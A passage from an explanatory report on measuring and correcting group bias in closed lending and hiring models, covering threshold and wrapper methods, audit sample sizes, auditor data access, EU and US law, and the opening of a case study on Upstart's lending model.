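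| Demographic parity difference before | Combinations | Gap shrank | Gap grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.2 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.069 to 0.092 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Below 0.05 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The largest improvements were in the law school data, where the gap for logistic regression fell from 0.329 to 0.011. But two of the eight evaluations used the same law school data, and they account for five of the nine successes in the top row. If those data are counted only once, the success rate is 6 of 11 or 7 of 12, depending on which evaluation is left out.

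Four of the five failures in the top row came from very small groups. When there are more than two groups, the demographic parity difference compares the highest rate with the lowest. The COMPAS test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and a group of one always has a rate of 0% or 100%. For logistic regression, the gap appeared to grow from 0.545 to 0.714, but among groups with at least 30 people in the test data, it shrank from 0.385 to 0.187. Excluding groups with fewer than 30 people also reversed the other COMPAS failure and both failures in a large census dataset, which raises the number of successes to 13 of 14. The data contain too few members of the smallest groups to tell whether they were treated fairly.

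The remaining failure was a random forest that predicted students' results in mathematics. Narla had chosen its thresholds on the same data that trained it. A random forest fits its training data almost perfectly, so its scores there look far more reliable than its scores for new people. When Narla held out a quarter of the training data and chose the thresholds on that quarter, the gap fell from 0.235 to 0.007 instead of rising to 0.363. Doing this also reversed the failure of another random forest, in the middle row of the table. However, for the other models on the same two datasets, held-out thresholds gave smaller improvements than the original ones, perhaps because holding out data left less for training. A bank that buys a closed model will usually choose thresholds on new data anyway.

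The evidence that thresholds harm models that are already nearly fair is weaker. The three increases were from 0.018 to 0.019, from 0.005 to 0.016 and from 0.009 to 0.031, all far below the 0.1 that researchers commonly accept. The last two come from agricultural loans, where the "protected attribute" was the type of business. In a further test on credit card data, with equalized odds as the goal, all three models started with gaps below 0.02 and also got worse. Measuring the gap first takes little effort, and a bank that finds almost no gap has little to gain from a correction.

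On Lending Club's consumer loans, the correction nearly closed the gap between income groups by flagging far more borrowers in every group. Here the models predict default, so a positive decision is bad for the borrower, who might be refused a loan. Before the correction, gradient boosting flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as the richest, although the poorest defaulted only 1.4 times as often. Afterward, the ratio was 0.97, but the share of borrowers flagged had risen from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, twice the actual default rate of 20%.

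The fairness requirement probably wasn't the main reason for this. Narla set ThresholdOptimizer to maximise balanced accuracy, which gives defaulters and repayers equal total weight. Since repayers were four times as common, each missed default counted as much as four false alarms. Even without a fairness requirement, maximising balanced accuracy would mean flagging anyone with a default risk above about 20%, rather than 50%. Narla acknowledges that the test did not separate the effect of this goal from that of the fairness requirement, so its figures for lost accuracy (up to 16 percentage points in the law school data) may overstate the loss caused by the fairness requirement.

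Like the reductions method, ThresholdOptimizer makes some decisions at random, so Narla had to fix the random seed to get repeatable results.

### Learned wrappers

Thresholds treat everyone in a group with the same score alike. A wrapper can also take other features into account, so it can correct the model more in places where it is more wrong. Soen, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Wrapping for Black-box Predictions*, correct a score p like this:

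corrected score = p^α / (p^α + (1 − p)^α)

This raises the odds, p / (1 − p), to the power α, so an α of 1 leaves the score unchanged. A score of 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1. If α is 2, the odds become 16 to 1 and the score 0.94. If α is 0.5, the odds become 2 to 1 and the score 0.67. A negative α reverses the prediction, so an α of −1 turns 0.8 into 0.2.

A positive α never moves a score across 0.5, so if the bank approves everyone above 0.5, the wrapper changes decisions only where α is zero or negative. A positive α can still move scores closer to 0.5 or further from it, which matters if the bank uses a different cut-off or sets interest rates by score.

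The value of α comes from a decision tree, which the method grows on data with known outcomes:

1. Start with one branch for each group.
2. Find the group for which the model's scores are worst.
3. In that group's branch, take the leaf that contains the most people and split it with a question about some feature. Choose the question that best separates people whose outcomes match the model's scores from people whose outcomes don't.
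4. Repeat from step 2.
5. Give each leaf its α. It is high where the model is confident and right, close to zero where the scores reveal little, and negative where the model is mostly wrong.

An auditor can read the finished tree to see whose scores the bank changed, and how.

Soen and colleagues illustrate this with an invented hiring model. Every applicant has a 70% chance of being hired, but the model's scores depend on age and on an irrelevant feature. The wrapper reduced the error for the worst-off age group from 1.09 to 0.62, measured by log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Even a perfect model would score 0.61, because the outcomes are partly random, so the wrapper removed almost all the avoidable error.

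The wrapper corrected a random forest that predicted income from California census data, with age (split at 25) as the protected attribute. It reduced the worst-off group's error more than a competing method that targets this error during training did. For equal opportunity, a cautious version of the wrapper left a smaller gap than Hardt and colleagues' method, which tended to be more accurate. A bolder version, which makes larger corrections, did best on the worst-off group's error but badly on equal opportunity. For demographic parity, the cautious version did about as well as its competitors on the gap but lost substantial accuracy. The wrapper sometimes failed on the German credit data, which Soen and colleagues attribute to the dataset's small size.

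Some wrappers use the protected attribute only while the bank is fitting them. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction*, describe an earlier method of this kind, FRAPPÉ, which adds a correction to the model's output. In its simplest form, the correction is a weighted sum of the applicant's features. The bank picks the weights that minimise

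average change in the predictions + λ × unfairness

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on fairness. The first part needs only applicants' features and the model's outputs. The second needs a sample of people whose protected attribute the bank knows.

Zhao and Ng keep this goal but replace the sum with a weighted average of the closed model's prediction and that of a small second model, which the bank trains itself. The weight can vary by applicant. A weighted average always lies between the two predictions, so it remains a valid probability, while a sum could rise above 1. Zhao and Ng tested the method on eight real datasets, including some for predicting amounts and survival times. They report that it can reduce gaps between groups, with a trade-off against accuracy that the user can adjust.

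### Averaging over both groups

If the closed model takes the protected attribute as an input, the bank can query it twice for each applicant, once as blue and once as green, and average the two scores:

fair score = (score as blue + score as green) / 2

*CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) tests counterfactual averaging for fair predictions, which averages the scores the model gives an applicant under each possible group. The method requires no training data, outcomes or knowledge of the applicant's real group. After averaging, two applicants who differ only in their group get the same score. If the model doesn't take group as an input, they already do, so averaging changes nothing.

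Averaging can do better than dropping the group column, because a model trained without the column may use a proxy instead. Suppose a model scores every blue applicant 0.7 and every green applicant 0.3, wherever they live. Averaging the two scores gives everyone 0.5, which closes the gap. Suppose also that 80% of blue applicants live in the north and 80% of green applicants live in the south. A model trained to predict these scores without the group column would give northerners 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 and southerners 0.38. The average score would be 0.57 for blue applicants and 0.43 for green applicants, so about a third of the original gap would remain.

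Arévalo and Oliva tested three kinds of model on three datasets. The table gives the demographic parity difference for logistic regression, with accuracy in brackets. The last column gives the results for equalized odds post-processing.

| Data and protected attribute | No correction | Averaging | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.187 (84.6%) | 0.116 (84.3%) | 0.091 (81.9%) |
| COMPAS, race | 0.236 (66.6%) | 0.163 (66.5%) | 0.033 (62.0%) |
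| German credit, age | 0.107 (74.2%) | 0.051 (73.8%) | 0.029 (71.9%) |

Averaging lowered accuracy very little but left about half to two thirds of the gap. It narrowed the gap less for other models. For a random forest on the Adult data, the gap fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, probably because the forest relied mostly on proxies such as marital status.

Arévalo and Oliva also state that, after averaging, the equalized odds gap is at most half the average change in score when the attribute flips. This bound can't hold in general, because a model that ignores the attribute has an average change of zero but can still have a gap caused by proxies. Their proof of demographic parity is sound, but it assumes that the other features are unrelated to the group, and they acknowledge that this is false in all three of their datasets. Like the pair test, the method also relies on the model's scores for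 some people who could hardly exist.

*TowerDebias* (Matloff and Mittal, 2024) averages over real people instead. The bank collects the vendor's scores for past applicants, computed using each applicant's actual group. For a new applicant, it averages the scores of the past applicants whose other features are most similar. The bank doesn't need to know the new applicant's group or anyone's outcome.

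Exact matches are rare. In a dataset of about 20,800 law students, Matloff and Mittal found only seven people with the same family income band, grade average and class of law school as one student. The bank therefore has to accept approximate matches and decide how many to use. Using more makes the average less noisy but also less relevant to the applicant. Because the average reflects the mix of groups among similar people, it approximates the score of a model trained without the group column. In the example with two postcodes, it would give northerners 0.62 and southerners 0.38, so the proxy would remain.

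### Closed language models as classifiers

A bank can also turn a general-purpose language model into a classifier by describing an applicant in words and asking whether the person will repay. Telling the model to treat groups equally is an easy repair to try, but its effects are inconsistent. In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) use the language model only to produce probabilities and use a small classifier of their own to make the fair decision.

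Their method builds on a mathematical result. If the protected attribute is unavailable at decision time, the most accurate classifier that satisfies a group fairness requirement such as demographic parity or equalized odds needs only a few facts about each person, namely the probability of each combination of label and group. The method therefore asks the language model for these:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question about the label, such as whether the person earns more than $50,000. Record the probability that the model assigns to each answer's letter.
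2. Ask which group the person belongs to, supposing that the income is above $50,000, and then again supposing that it isn't.
3. Multiply to get the joint probabilities: P(label and group) = P(label) × P(group, given the label).
4. Calibrate these against people whose labels and groups are known, using logistic regression. This corrects systematic errors, such as overconfidence or a habit of choosing the first option.
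5. Train a fair classifier on the calibrated probabilities.

For a yes-or-no label and two groups, four numbers now represent each person. The fifth step can use any of several algorithms, including the reductions method, because the bank is training its own small model and not the closed one. LinearPost, another option, makes each decision from a weighted sum of the probabilities and finds the weights by solving a linear program.

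For demographic parity, this works much like one round of the reductions method. Suppose a wrong decision costs 1, and closing the gap takes an extra cost of 0.2 for each blue approval and a discount of 0.2 for each green one. An applicant has these probabilities:

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Green | 0.36 | 0.44 |

The chance of repayment is 0.45, so an ordinary classifier would deny the loan. But the applicant is probably green, so the expected cost of approval is 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.43. This is lower than the expected cost of denial, 0.45, so the fair classifier approves the loan without having seen the applicant's group.

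Xian and colleagues tested the method on five datasets. Three contain tables: Adult, a newer census dataset with five racial categories, and COMPAS. The other two contain text, and the tasks are to guess people's occupations from short biographies and to detect toxic comments that mention religions. The researchers used one closed model, OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024, and three open ones: Google's Gemma 3 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. With the open models, they could also compare the method with classifiers trained on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model computes internally.

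They plotted accuracy against disparity for each combination and compared the areas under the curves. They weighted low disparities more heavily and measured the area only up to the disparity of the most accurate classifier they found. For demographic parity, that limit was 0.18 on the Adult data, 0.22 on COMPAS and 0.31 on the newer census data. The method worked with all four language models, and generally worked better with more capable ones. Its curves were mostly better than those for embeddings, and sometimes better than those for classifiers trained directly on the original tables.

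The advantage depends on how much data the bank has. On the Adult data, the method did best with fewer than 1,000 labelled examples, because four numbers per person leave little room for overfitting. With more examples, it stopped improving, and classifiers trained on the original table overtook it. A bank with thousands of past loans may therefore do better by training an ordinary model.

When Xian and colleagues left out the questions about the group, the trade-off between accuracy and fairness got worse in nearly all cases. COMPAS was an exception, probably because the language models could hardly infer a defendant's race from the record. Guesses based on their answers had a balanced accuracy of only 66%, where chance would give 50%.

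The method depends on the provider returning probabilities, and some closed models return only text. At the time of the experiments, OpenAI's service gave log probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens (words or pieces of words). That is enough for questions with a few lettered answers, but not always for a choice between 28 occupations, so the researchers filled in a very low value for any missing answer.

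If no probabilities are available, Xian and colleagues suggest asking the same question many times with random sampling and counting the answers, or asking the model to state its confidence in words. With 100 samples per question, a probability near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.05, but three questions take 300 queries per applicant. Asking for stated confidence takes far fewer queries but may need more calibration. Probabilities are also less useful when a model reasons at length before answering, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model writes the letter. The letter's probability will then be close to 0 or 1 even if the case was difficult.

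### Is it fair to use different thresholds?

Group-specific thresholds repair one kind of bias but create another, because they treat people differently based on their race or sex. A rejected applicant can easily understand this new bias. In the example with 200 borrowers, the equal opportunity rule approves a green applicant with a score of 0.6 and denies a blue one with the same score. If the model ignores the group, the correction raises individual discrimination from 0% to 25%, because the 50 borrowers with scores between 0.5 and 0.7 would get a different decision in the other group.

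One reply is that people with equal scores aren't always equally likely to repay. Among borrowers who scored between 0.5 and 0.7, 60% of the green group repaid, but only 40% of the blue group did. A single threshold ignores this difference. But the reply justifies only part of the correction. In the credit score study, the most profitable thresholds already accounted for such differences between races, and the equal opportunity rule still reduced profit by 7%. The rule must therefore have approved some people in one group who were less likely to repay than people it denied in another.

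Hardt and colleagues accept that their method can amount to a kind of affirmative action, and defend it by arguing that the lender should bear the cost of its own uncertainty. They also show that statistics alone can't establish whether a correction removes discrimination or compensates for something else. In one of their scenarios, a score combines a person's financial record with a feature that merely reveals race, such as the language spoken at home. In the other, the score depends only on wealth, which affects repayment and differs between races. They choose the numbers so that scores, races and outcomes have exactly the same statistics in both scenarios, so the correction is the same too. It removes racial profiling in the first scenario, and in the second it adjusts for a difference in wealth by treating the races differently. Telling the scenarios apart requires knowing what the features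 mean, and that information may not be available for a closed model.

Another reply is to use a method that doesn't need the protected attribute when it makes a decision.

| Method | What the model must return | Data needed to fit it | Needs the applicant's group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group thresholds | Scores | Groups; outcomes too, except for demographic parity | Yes |
| Random changes to decisions | Decisions | Groups; outcomes too, except for demographic parity | Yes |
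| Tree-based wrapper | Scores | Groups and outcomes | Yes, or a guess |
| FRAPPÉ and weighted averages | Scores | Groups; outcomes for some measures | No |
| Averaging over both groups | Scores, with the group as an input | None | No |
| Averaging over similar people | Scores | Groups | No |
| LinearPost with a language model | Probabilities of labels and groups | Groups and outcomes | No |

Some of these methods guess the group instead. Soen and colleagues suggest replacing the group branches of their tree with a second tree that predicts the protected attribute from other features, though they warn that such proxies may not be appropriate in every field. LinearPost approved the applicant in the example because of an 80% chance that the applicant was green. A blue applicant with the same features would also have got the loan, so the rule passes a pair test, but someone who objects to decisions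 based on race may see little difference between using race and estimating it.

Averaging over both groups is the easiest method to defend because it treats every applicant identically and doesn't guess anyone's group, but it removes less of the gap. On COMPAS, it reduced the difference between the races by about 30%, compared with about 85% for equalized odds post-processing, which uses each defendant's race.

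## What access does an audit or repair of a proprietary model need?

The methods described so far assume that someone has the data they need. With a proprietary model, the vendor usually has the model and its training data, a bank that uses the model has records of its own applicants, and an outside auditor may have none of these. An audit only measures bias, so it can often work with a sample of decisions. A repair needs more, and possibly no single organisation has all of it.

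### Queries, records and training data

Decision records show how a model treated real applicants. If they include each applicant's group, they are enough to measure a gap in approval rates, but they can't show whether an applicant would have got a different decision as a member of another group. They may also mix the model's decisions with those of loan officers who overruled it.

An auditor who can query a model can test whether group membership affects its decisions by submitting pairs of applicants who differ only in their group. The auditor can also do this before anyone uses the model. But the size of the measured gap between groups depends on which applicants the auditor submits. If real applicants in one group have lower incomes than those in the other, and the auditor's invented applicants don't reflect that difference, the audit will probably underestimate the gap.

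Training data may contain prejudiced decisions, or hardly anyone from one group. But Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the same data can produce many models, some fairer than others, so an auditor can't tell from the data alone how the finished model behaves. The training procedure alone isn't enough either, though an auditor may find a poor design choice in it. For example, around 2017, Facebook's ranking algorithm gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as "likes". The company's own data scientists found that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation, but the public learned this only in 2021, from a whistleblower.

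### How many decisions an audit needs

Suppose a model approves 50% of blue applicants and 40% of green ones. An auditor who samples n₁ people from one group and n₂ from the other will measure the gap with this standard error:

standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂)

With 100 people per group, the standard error of the gap is √(0.25 / 100 + 0.24 / 100) = 0.07. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 14 points, so a measured gap of 10 points is compatible with no true gap. The margin falls to about 4 points with 1,000 people per group and to 2 points with about 4,700.

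An audit's margin of error depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. With 1,900 blue applicants and 100 green ones, the margin is about 10 percentage points, compared with about 4 for 1,000 of each. An auditor with query access can choose groups of equal size, but one with only decision records has to use the group sizes in those records. Comparing true positive rates reduces the sample further, because the auditor can use only people with a positive label.

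For estimating a classifier's gap, more queries help much more than access to its internal layers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers with a wide range of gaps, then trained other neural networks to estimate each classifier's gap from between 4 and 100 queries. As long as the estimating network was reasonably large, more queries reduced its average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Access to the classifier's internal layers reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. Internal access adds little because a gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which queries already reveal. That explanation should apply to a bank's model too, but the figures may not, because the classifiers had just five inputs and synthetic data.

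### Stopping early

An auditor with a limited number of queries can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, as in the simulations by Pitsiorlas and colleagues. For their tolerance of 5 points, the auditor calculates this after every query:

Λ = ln(highest likelihood with a gap above 0.05 / highest likelihood with a gap of 0.05 or less)

Each likelihood is the probability of the decisions seen so far, given the pair of approval rates that fits them best within that limit. There are three possible results:

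- If Λ reaches 2.77, the decisions are 16 times as likely under a violation, and the auditor reports one.
- If Λ falls to −1.56, they are about a fifth as likely under a violation, and the auditor reports compliance.
- If neither happens within 4,000 queries, or before the auditor runs out of people to submit, the result is inconclusive.

Suppose the auditor has seen decisions for 100 people from each group, with approval rates of 50% and 40%. Of the pairs of rates within the tolerance, about 47.5% and 42.5% fits the decisions best. The decisions are only 1.3 times as likely under the observed rates as under that pair, so the audit continues. If the observed rates stayed the same, the ratio would reach 16 after about 1,100 people per group.

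The method works well when the gap is far from the tolerance. All 20 simulated audits found the violation when the gap was 0.17, and 15 of 20 found it when the gap was 0.092, with the rest inconclusive. When Pitsiorlas and colleagues audited a 0.075 gap in true positive rates, only 4 of 20 audits found the violation and 16 were inconclusive. A test that used all 3,362 eligible people was right every time, but this was almost guaranteed because the researchers had calculated the correct answer from those same people.

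Wrong verdicts occurred in 2 of the 20 runs for one combination of data, model and measure, and in none for the other seven combinations. However, the thresholds do not guarantee a particular error rate, because the theory behind them covers a simpler kind of test. A regulator who treated "inconclusive" as a pass would have missed most of the violations of 0.075.

An auditor can also save queries by choosing them well. The method in *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) tracks which surrogate models match the closed model's answers so far. Of these, it takes the two with the largest and smallest gaps and queries the cases on which they differ most. The auditor still needs to know each case's label and group.

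### When the data are reduced or disguised

Companies and agencies that share data with auditors often remove or alter some of it to protect people's privacy. Zaccour and colleagues simulated the effects in two case studies. In one, a model predicted which of 25,835 people on parole in Georgia would reoffend within three years. In the other, a model predicted which of 221,702 low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. The auditor was looking for racial disparities, and had one of three levels of access:

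- tables of right and wrong decisions for each group
- individual records with the model's decisions, or with the ability to query the model
- individual records without decisions, plus the type of model and its settings, so that the auditor could train a copy

All three have real examples. The third resembles a 2023 project by the French group La Quadrature du Net, which rebuilt a fraud detection model used by the family allowance fund and tested it on invented people.

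Privacy protection did the least damage to tables of decisions. Zaccour and colleagues added random noise to the tables to achieve differential privacy. With the full samples and moderate noise, every estimate stayed within the 95% confidence interval of an audit with perfect data. Only very heavy noise or small samples caused problems. But auditors can't use tables to explain a disparity or run a pair test.

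Estimates for individual records were less stable. The next table shows the share that stayed within the same interval, averaged over both case studies, each with a small and a large disparity.

| What the auditor received | With decisions or queries | With a copy of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the records | 68% | 68% |
| All records, without the least important feature | 54% | 25% |
| All records, with 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 72% | 25% |
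| Synthetic records | About 3% | About 3% |

The best possible result for the copied model is 68%, because the auditor has to use the other 70% of the records to train it. The missing feature causes errors only if the auditor queries the model with incomplete records. If the records already contain the model's decisions, the model made them with all the features, so the auditor can still measure the gap correctly.

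An estimate outside the interval may be only a little too high or low and still identify the right group as disadvantaged. But when the true gap was 7 points, more than 10% of small samples (1,000 people) pointed to the wrong group. The formula for the standard error gives a rate below 2%. The simulation's rate is probably higher because it also resampled each sample and trained a new model for each split of the data.

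Synthetic records almost always made disparities look smaller than they were. In data from one generator, PrivBayes, treatment looked equal however large the real gap was. Zaccour and colleagues created the large gaps artificially, by reassigning people's race after the model had made its decisions. Such a pattern may be harder for a generator to copy than real discrimination, but the synthetic data was almost as inaccurate for the original, smaller gaps. A bank that repairs a model using synthetic records, as Angelozzi and Arcolezi did, therefore still needs real records to check the result.

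In a summary for general readers in *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) advise taking a disparity seriously even if the data behind it are imperfect, because incomplete data are more likely to hide disparities. This is sound advice for large gaps, but in their simulations, missing values in one group's records could also make a fair model look biased.

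### When nobody recorded the protected attribute

All of these audits assume that the auditor knows each person's group, but many lenders and employers never ask for it. The auditor can leave out people whose group is unknown, but this shrinks the sample and may skew it. If only 800 of 2,000 applicants state their race, and 200 of those are green, the margin of error on the gap is about 8 points.

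An auditor who lacks group labels can guess them from other features. Suppose the guess is right for 80% of people in each of two equally sized groups, and the model approves 60% of blue applicants and 20% of green ones. Among people the auditor guesses to be blue, the approval rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%. Among those guessed to be green, it is 28%, so the auditor measures a gap of 24 points instead of the true 40.

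This assumes that wrong guesses are unrelated to the model's decisions. If the auditor guesses from postcode and the model also relies on postcode, the auditor can overestimate the gap instead. Suppose that 80% of blue applicants live in the north, 80% of green applicants live in the south, and the model approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south. The real gap is 80% − 20% = 60 points, but an auditor who assumes that all northerners are blue and all southerners are green will measure 100 points.

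### Is query access enough?

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should get at least query access. Unlike training data and source code, it provides evidence about the model that people will encounter. It also keeps the vendor's algorithm and data private, and the same test works on different kinds of model, so auditors can repeat it easily. But they don't consider query access sufficient for every purpose. For example, it can't reveal what the developers intended, which often matters in American law.

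Casper and colleagues argue for giving auditors more than query access. A model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks to try. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its underlying reasoning is biased. Auditors also can't use queries to separate the model from any filters around it, which makes it harder to trace a problem to its source. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, add that gradients can reveal which features most influence a decision, including sensitive ones.

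People who disagree about how much access an audit needs are mostly concerned with different questions. An auditor measuring a gap in approval rates needs enough suitable cases and has little use for gradients. If a loan model has a column for race, a pair test can measure that column's influence with queries alone. This is harder with a language model that reads free text, because a name, a school or a turn of phrase can suggest someone's race. A provider may also show auditors unrepresentative behaviour. Goyal and colleagues found that access to internal layers helped much more with detecting this than with measuring a gap.

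Casper and colleagues describe a form of deeper access in which the auditor can run any calculation on the model but can't copy its parameters. This would be enough to compute influence functions, the step in Verma and colleagues' method that can't be done with train and predict alone. The vendor could return a ranking of the training examples without revealing any gradients.

### Why a repair needs more than an audit

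An auditor can measure a gap once with a few thousand cases. Anyone repairing the model by retraining it needs its training data and the ability to run the train function, often dozens of times. They also need the protected attribute for at least a sample of people to check each new model on.

Verma and colleagues' claim that accessible training data are enough does not extend to repairing a vendor's model. A regulator who can read the training data can look for prejudiced labels, but can't delete them and retrain the model. If the regulator trains a different model on the same data, any improvement applies only to the new model.

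The vendor and the bank can sometimes divide the work. The vendor trains ten versions of its model with different settings or different examples removed. The bank scores its past applicants with each version, measures the gaps between groups using its own records of protected attributes, and tells the vendor which version it prefers. This way, neither has to share its data with the other. However, the vendor has to be willing, and the bank needs applicants it didn't use in choosing the version to measure that version's gap.

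### Three kinds of closed model

| | Vendor's scoring model | Service trained on the bank's data | Language model with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can run the train function? | Vendor | Bank | Bank, for the last stage only |
| Who has the training data? | Vendor | Bank | Bank has its own examples; vendor has the rest |
| What can the bank change alone? | Outputs | Training data, weights (if accepted), outputs | Its own examples, outputs |

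A credit-scoring vendor may have trained its model on loans from many lenders. A bank that buys the scores can audit them using its own applicants, but it can't repair the model by deleting rows from its own records, because the vendor didn't train the model on them. Without the vendor's help, the bank can only correct the scores.

Verma and colleagues' claim best fits a service trained on the bank's own data, because the bank can change the data and retrain as often as it can pay to. At a hypothetical price of $5 a run, 29 rounds of the reductions method would cost $145, and testing 100 blocks of data ten times each would cost $5,000. Leaving out each of the 45,222 people in the Adult data in turn would cost about $226,000. The service may also update its algorithm between runs. The bank can check for this by training on the unchanged data at the start and again at the end, and seeing whether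 the two models have similar gaps.

Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on new examples. A fine-tuning service is therefore a train function, but most of the model's training happened earlier, on data that the bank can't see. Deleting or reweighing the bank's examples can reduce bias that came from them. Bias from the original data may remain, although the bank can try to counteract it by adding examples.

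The bank can get some idea of where the bias comes from by measuring the gap before and after fine-tuning, a comparison Tlaie and Farrell recommend for fairness in general. If the gap grows from 2 points to 10, the bank's own examples are the likely cause, and removing some of them may help. If the gap was already 10 points and barely changes, searching those examples will probably reveal little. The result is harder to interpret when the original model performs the task badly, because a model that approves almost everyone has a small gap whatever it has learned about the groups.

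This repair also requires the provider to let customers fine-tune the model the bank wants and to keep that version available. The bank should check both before planning a long series of retrainings. Otherwise, it may have to start again on a different model with different inherited biases.

### Inspecting a hidden training set

A customer can sometimes learn about training data from the model's outputs alone. Xu (2023), in *Private Training Set Inspection in MLaaS*, describes a method for customers who pay a provider to build a dataset and train a model on it, but who receive only the model. The customer, or an inspector with more resources, does the following:

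1. Collect data from people or organisations like those in the hidden dataset.
2. Train "shadow" models on some of these sources and leave out others.
3. Learn how a model's outputs differ between sources that it trained on and sources that it didn't.
4. Use this pattern to infer which of the known sources are in the hidden dataset.
5. Estimate the fairness and diversity of the hidden dataset from those sources.

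Xu reports good results for a language-processing task, but the method requires a random sample from the population that the training data came from. Xu acknowledges that such a sample may be hard to get. It would be especially hard to get for a language model trained on a vast and undisclosed collection of text.

The method could reveal that a provider neglected some group, but it can't produce the training examples, so the customer still can't delete or reweight them.

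### European law

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring and recruitment tools. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026 delayed these duties, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives the same dates.

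An Annex III system that is on the market before December 2027 is subject to these duties only if the vendor substantially modifies it afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 anyway. If retraining a model to reduce its bias counts as a substantial modification, a vendor could avoid the duties by not retraining the model.

As adopted in 2024, Article 74 of the Act gives national market surveillance authorities full access to the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems where they need it for their work. They can demand source code only if other checks have proved insufficient. Customers get much less access. From December 2027, Article 13 requires vendors to give them instructions that cover, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups, along with relevant information about the training data. It doesn't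 entitle them to the data themselves. Neither article gives independent researchers or journalists access.

The 2026 amendments also expanded the role of the AI Office, the EU's central enforcement body. According to Orrick, the office is now the only supervisor for systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company developed both, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can request information and carry out inspections, remotely or on site.

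The rule on sensitive data already applies. Article 4a allows companies to process data about race, religion, health or sexual orientation to find and correct bias. Before the amendment, only providers of high-risk systems could do this. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), organisations that use a system can also cause bias, and bias can arise in systems outside the high-risk category. The permission therefore now covers a bank that uses a vendor's model, as well as providers and users of other AI systems.

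According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, the processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose. Zaccour and colleagues' results would help a bank argue that synthetic data are inadequate. The company must keep the data secure, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It may therefore have to collect the data again to check a year later whether the bias has returned.

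Article 4a also forbids the company from transferring the sensitive data or giving other parties access to them. On a plain reading, a bank can't use this permission to send applicants' race to a vendor for retraining or to an outside auditor. This makes the division of work described above more attractive, because the bank can test the vendor's versions without sharing anyone's race. The article doesn't require banks that use a vendor's model to look for bias. It also doesn't cover sex or age, which EU law doesn't classify as special categories of data.

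Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act leaves EU data protection law unchanged, apart from Article 4a and one other article. An auditor who wants records about individual people therefore still needs a legal basis under that law.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires annual independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, and it gives approved researchers access to data. Zaccour and colleagues list training data and source code among the data that can be shared. But the act doesn't apply to a bank's loan model or a welfare agency's fraud detection system.

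### American law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, is one of the few American laws that specifically require bias audits. Employers may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and a summary of the results is public. According to Cen and Alur, the auditor must compare selection rates or scores by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

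The audit works mainly from decision records. The auditor must use historical data from the employer or, in some cases, from other users of the tool, and may use test data only if there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant result. The rules don't define "statistically significant", and they let the auditor decide how to access the model. They forbid guessing anyone's race or sex. An employer that never asked applicants for this information may therefore have thousands of records that can't be audited, and would then need test data and someone who can query the tool. The law requires the employer to publish a summary, but not to repair a tool that does badly.

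California's rules are less useful to someone investigating a biased classifier. Its consumer privacy law requires risk assessments from businesses whose data processing poses a significant risk to people's privacy, but the assessments need not reveal trade secrets. Its newer law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents. Goyal and colleagues note that the definition covers mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a lender's biased scores would not qualify.

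## What happened when systems in use were repaired?

Auditors, researchers and journalists have described in detail three attempts to repair systems in use: an American lending model, an algorithm that picks patients for extra care, and a welfare-fraud model in Amsterdam. In all three cases, someone could retrain the model or a close copy and measure the result. Results on new cases are known only for the repaired Amsterdam model.

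### Upstart's lending model

Upstart, an American lending platform, uses a model to predict whether applicants will default or repay early, and banks and investors use the results to approve and price consumer loans. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that lenders' use of education data could penalise people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed this, but in December 2020 it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor that could recommend changes but not order them.

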